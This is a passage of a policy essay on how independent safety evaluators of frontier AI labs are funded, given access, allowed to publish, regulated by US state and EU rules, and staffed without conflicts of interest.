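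Two of the proposals differ on what should happen when a lab refuses an evaluator's request without a good reason, for example a request for the logs of its safety monitoring system. Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, treating the refusal as evidence against the lab. Under *Key Institutional Considerations*, the evaluator would report insufficient evidence to judge the monitoring system, and the lab would not get a passing result. An adverse inference gives the lab a stronger reason to cooperate, but it could be unfair if the logs contain real security secrets.

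*Key Institutional Considerations* therefore proposes an arbitration authority whose decisions would be final and legally binding. The lab could propose other evidence, and the arbitrator would decide whether it was good enough. METR had nobody to appeal to if Anthropic declined a request during the November assessment.

Computing power is part of access too. OpenAI cites a test of hacking skills by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which models performed up to 59% better when their budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and were still improving at the higher figure. An evaluator that relies on free tokens could therefore underestimate a dangerous model if the lab provides too few. OpenAI recommends that reports state the token budget and describe any score limited by it as a lower bound. This would warn readers, but the evaluator would still need its own money to run the larger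 test.

OpenAI also asks evaluators who measure its models' abilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own software for AI agents. This makes technical sense, since a model can fail a long task merely because the software around it loses track of earlier steps. Independent evaluators should be free to add other software, and AEF-1 protects that freedom by letting them choose their methods.

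### Who controls publication

OpenAI's 2025 terms let it review and approve evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Contract excerpts it released treat the outputs of unreleased models, and the evaluator's own work based on them, as confidential. The agreement's terms are also confidential.

A lab's right to check accuracy can easily become a right to argue about interpretation. Suppose an evaluator writes that a model's safeguards "often" fail, and the lab thinks a 10% failure rate doesn't justify the word. If the evaluator needs the lab's approval to publish, it may have to choose a milder word or publish nothing. SecureBio's practice under AEF-1 is safer because developers can identify confidential information but can't remove unfavourable results.

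Under another of OpenAI's excerpts, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. Leading labs release a new model about every two months on average, according to *Key Institutional Considerations*, so a finding kept secret for two years could come out after about a dozen newer models. Evaluators may publish sooner if their results come from a publicly released version. Results from an earlier test version stay restricted even after OpenAI launches the model, unless OpenAI approves them.

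OpenAI has approved critical work, and METR and Apollo have both published reports on its models. OpenAI also deserves credit for releasing excerpts from its contracts with evaluators, since most labs' contracts remain secret. Brundage and colleagues want all such contracts to use standard terms, which would make it harder for a lab to find an evaluator willing to accept worse ones.

The playbook gives detailed advice on what reports should disclose about a test, including the software, the number of attempts and the checks for cheating, but it doesn't mention disclosing who paid for the test or whether the testers own shares in the lab. A report could follow the playbook completely and still leave readers unaware of a serious conflict of interest.

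Governments have also focused on methods. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, published a best practice document on automated evaluations of models. According to UK AISI, the British member, Canada's institute has argued for being as transparent as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon.

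*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes that the lab and an oversight body receive each report in full, while the public gets a structured statement of the result, its scope and its limits. If such a rule had covered METR's November assessment, an official body would already have the evidence that Anthropic redacted, but Liam Byrne's parliamentary committee would still have no automatic right to see it.

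The table compares the texts that deal with the terms of individual evaluations.

| Text | Equity | Payment | Access | Publication and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Recusal for "direct equity" in the evaluated company, including a family member's | Cannot depend on results | "Sufficient access and resources" | Evaluators disclose conflicts, methods and results, and protect sensitive information |
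| Brundage and colleagues | Lead auditors hold no "direct equity"; others disclose theirs | No "material revenue dependence" on one client; outside payer from level 3 | "Deep, secure access"; adverse inference after an unjustified refusal | Public summary or redacted report; full version for the company's board and sometimes regulators |
| *Key Institutional Considerations* | Adopts AEF-1's recusal rule | Compulsory pooled fund | Binding arbitration | Public statement; full report for the company and an oversight body |
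| OpenAI, 2025 terms | No rule | Offered to all; never "contingent on the results" | Deeper access where OpenAI considers it necessary | OpenAI must "review and approve" publications |
| OpenAI, 2026 playbook | No rule | No rule | Testing guidance, and reasoning records where needed | Detailed disclosure of methods; no rule on publication rights or conflicts |

### A pooled fund for evaluations

Evaluators would have less reason to worry about losing a client if labs paid into a common fund and someone else chose the evaluator. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for a voluntary version, the AI Assessment Fund. Frontier labs would contribute to it, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are labs, would provide the initial capital.

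The Frontier Model Forum could usefully start such a fund but is an awkward choice to run it. Its report on outside assessments (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes them as a way to confirm a lab's findings, make its methods more robust or supplement its expertise, "where appropriate". Under that approach, labs decide when they need an assessment. A voluntary fund would also depend on labs continuing to pay after bad results.

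Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals over what users may post, shows that a company can voluntarily give its overseer some financial independence. Meta put $130 million for six years into a trust that it cannot revoke, and the trust holds the board members' contracts, according to *Key Institutional Considerations*. Meta therefore can't punish the board for an unwelcome decision by taking that money back. But the board relies on Meta for further payments, so the pressure to please Meta may return as the money runs out.

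*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a fund that labs would have to pay into by law, with fees based on the size and complexity of the work. Businesses that use labs' models would contribute later, if they also needed evaluations. An administrator separate from both labs and evaluators would run the fund:

1. A designation body decides which evaluators are qualified for each kind of work.
2. Qualified evaluators bid by submitting a plan for the evaluation.
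3. A committee compares the plans on technical quality, expertise and security, and compares prices only among those that are good enough.
4. The lab may object if the chosen evaluator has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.
5. The administrator pays as the evaluator completes agreed stages, whatever it finds.

Evaluators would get no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Ruling out a bonus for failures is sensible, because an evaluator paid for every problem would have a reason to exaggerate. The administrator wouldn't need to see the findings.

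The cost of the audits would be a small burden for the labs. If five labs each had two level 2 audits a year, at the minimum estimate of $1 million per audit, the total would be $10 million, or $2 million per lab. That total equals the entire annual budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But even at three times the price, each lab would pay $6 million a year, a tiny expense for a company worth $852 billion.

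A compulsory fund would deal with evaluators' fear of losing a client's fees better than a revenue limit does. It wouldn't by itself give them access, so the proposal also needs an arbitrator with legal powers.

The fund would also create a new dependence, because evaluators would want to please its administrator. The administrator might be vulnerable to political pressure or lobbying by labs, and the American centre's recent history suggests this is a serious risk. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests protecting the designation body from political shifts, possibly by making it a nonprofit, but whoever appoints its leaders will still have some influence.

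The administrator would also have trouble telling careful work from lenient work, since a judgement that a risk is low is hard to check. The proposal reserves money for repeat evaluations that neither the labs nor the original evaluator can veto. These resemble the surprise checks in Gujarat, but without the random assignment of auditors. With only two or three qualified bidders, the committee might keep choosing the same one.

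The people proposing the fund may have interests of their own. The fund would offer grants for shared testing methods, and *Key Institutional Considerations* discloses that two of its authors organise FRAME, an initiative that develops such methods. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, but an evaluator shouldn't help decide which evaluators the fund pays, and the proposal rightly bars that.

Brundage and colleagues consider several other payers but don't recommend one yet, because there is little evidence on which would work best. They see promise in insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. That incentive is weakest for the worst disasters, because an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether the damage is $2 billion or $200 billion. Some insurers also already refuse to cover harm from AI.

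### What the law requires

Among the US states that *Key Institutional Considerations* lists as of October 2026, only Illinois has enacted a law requiring outside audits of frontier labs. Other states have set up voluntary schemes for "independent verification organisations", a legal term for approved evaluators.

| Law or bill | Status | Outside evaluation | Who approves evaluators, and on what terms |
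|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Compulsory for large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | No approving body specified; auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Voluntary | A state agency, on evidence of "expertise, independence, and documented methods" |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Voluntary pilot with up to five evaluators | The Department of Consumer Protection |
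| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Voluntary | The attorney general, if the evaluator is independent of the AI industry |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Compulsory for very large developers, every six months | The Department of Commerce |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Every six months for frontier models | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

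California also requires AI auditors to register by 2029, and Virginia has commissioned a study. Neither federal proposal had become law by early December 2026.

Illinois law requires labs to get an audit but names no body to approve the auditors. California will approve evaluators, though it doesn't require any lab to hire one. Illinois could accept California's approval as evidence that an auditor is suitable, if California applies a demanding test.

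The term "financially independent" could exclude very few evaluators or nearly all of them. METR uses free tokens, Apollo charges fees, and Transluce accepts donations from lab employees. Officials who read the term strictly might bar each of them from auditing a lab that supports it in this way. On the loosest reading, an auditor could get most of its income from a lab as long as it owned no shares.

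In Connecticut, a verified company can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which presumably helps it defend itself if sued. This gives companies good reason both to seek an evaluation and to prefer an evaluator likely to pass them. The state's choice of evaluators therefore matters more than it would if a pass had no legal value.

The Great American AI Act would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct. This would help an evaluator that fears a lab will sue over a harsh report. But it would also protect a careless evaluator that missed an obvious danger, so the government would need to be willing to revoke licences. Ohio's bill would let the state revoke a licence if an evaluator lost its independence.

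The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but labs that sign it are presumed to comply with the AI Act. Many labs had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese labs had not. Signatories must get independent outside evaluations, including after release, if they can find qualified evaluators, according to Brundage and colleagues. Signatories must also describe these evaluations in a report to regulators, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so officials can learn of findings that the public doesn't see.

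The exception for labs that can't find a qualified evaluator creates a problem for strict independence tests. The stricter the test, the fewer evaluators will pass it, and the more easily a lab can truthfully say that none was available.

### Whether enough independent experts exist

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI in January 2026. Apollo had about 15 to 20 staff and METR between 21 and 50. According to *Key Institutional Considerations*, the pool also overlaps heavily with lab staff and the evaluators that labs hire.

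Suppose an evaluator has twelve people who could lead an audit of how a lab trains its models. Five own shares in that lab or a rival, and three others left a lab within the past year. Rules that exclude all eight would leave four people, who could do one careful audit but not two a year at each of five labs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also recommends rotating evaluators so they don't become too familiar with a lab, which would require still more people.

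One reply is that equity rules exclude people only until they sell their shares, which Anthropic's listing has made easier. A ban on anyone who has ever worked at a lab would be far more restrictive because it would be permanent. Cooling-off periods fall between the two. A researcher who leaves a lab in December 2026 could complete a one-year wait just before Illinois's first mandatory audits in 2028.

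Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could also use recent lab employees for limited technical tasks. They acknowledge that a lead auditor might then be a front for a conflicted subcontractor who did all the work. They recommend making lead auditors sign their findings, which improved results in financial auditing. Signing gives lead auditors a personal reason to check the work, but it helps only if they know enough to notice a mistake.

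Much of an audit doesn't require experience at a lab. Brundage and colleagues point out that ordinary security testing is a mature profession, and its practitioners can check how well a lab protects its models from theft. Others who haven't worked at a lab could interview staff, examine records or test whether a lab follows its own rules. Former lab employees are most valuable for judging training methods and technical safety arguments, so exceptions could be limited to that work.

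If an audit needs someone with a conflict of interest, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to justify the exception and disclose it prominently. The written waivers that American officials with conflicts must get in advance are a useful model. An oversight body should decide whether to approve each exception, since an evaluator that is short of staff has a reason to approve its own.

Training could enlarge the pool of evaluators over time. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes professional certificates and practical examinations, some hidden among an evaluator's normal cases so that she doesn't know when she is being tested. Hidden tests could reveal leniency as well as incompetence. For example, an examiner could give several evaluators a model with a known flaw, tell them it came from a particular lab, and see who reported the flaw. Nobody has yet set up the institutions to run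 such tests.

Evaluators and lab staff often share friends and ideas about which risks matter, and rules on shares can't change that. *Key Institutional Considerations* cites research describing this as "cultural or social entanglement." Even if every evaluator sold her shares, the group might still overlook the same dangers. New recruits from medicine, accounting or security would also reduce this problem by bringing different assumptions, though they would need time to learn how frontier models work. People from the Global South are also underrepresented among those who evaluate AI's effects on society, according to research cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*
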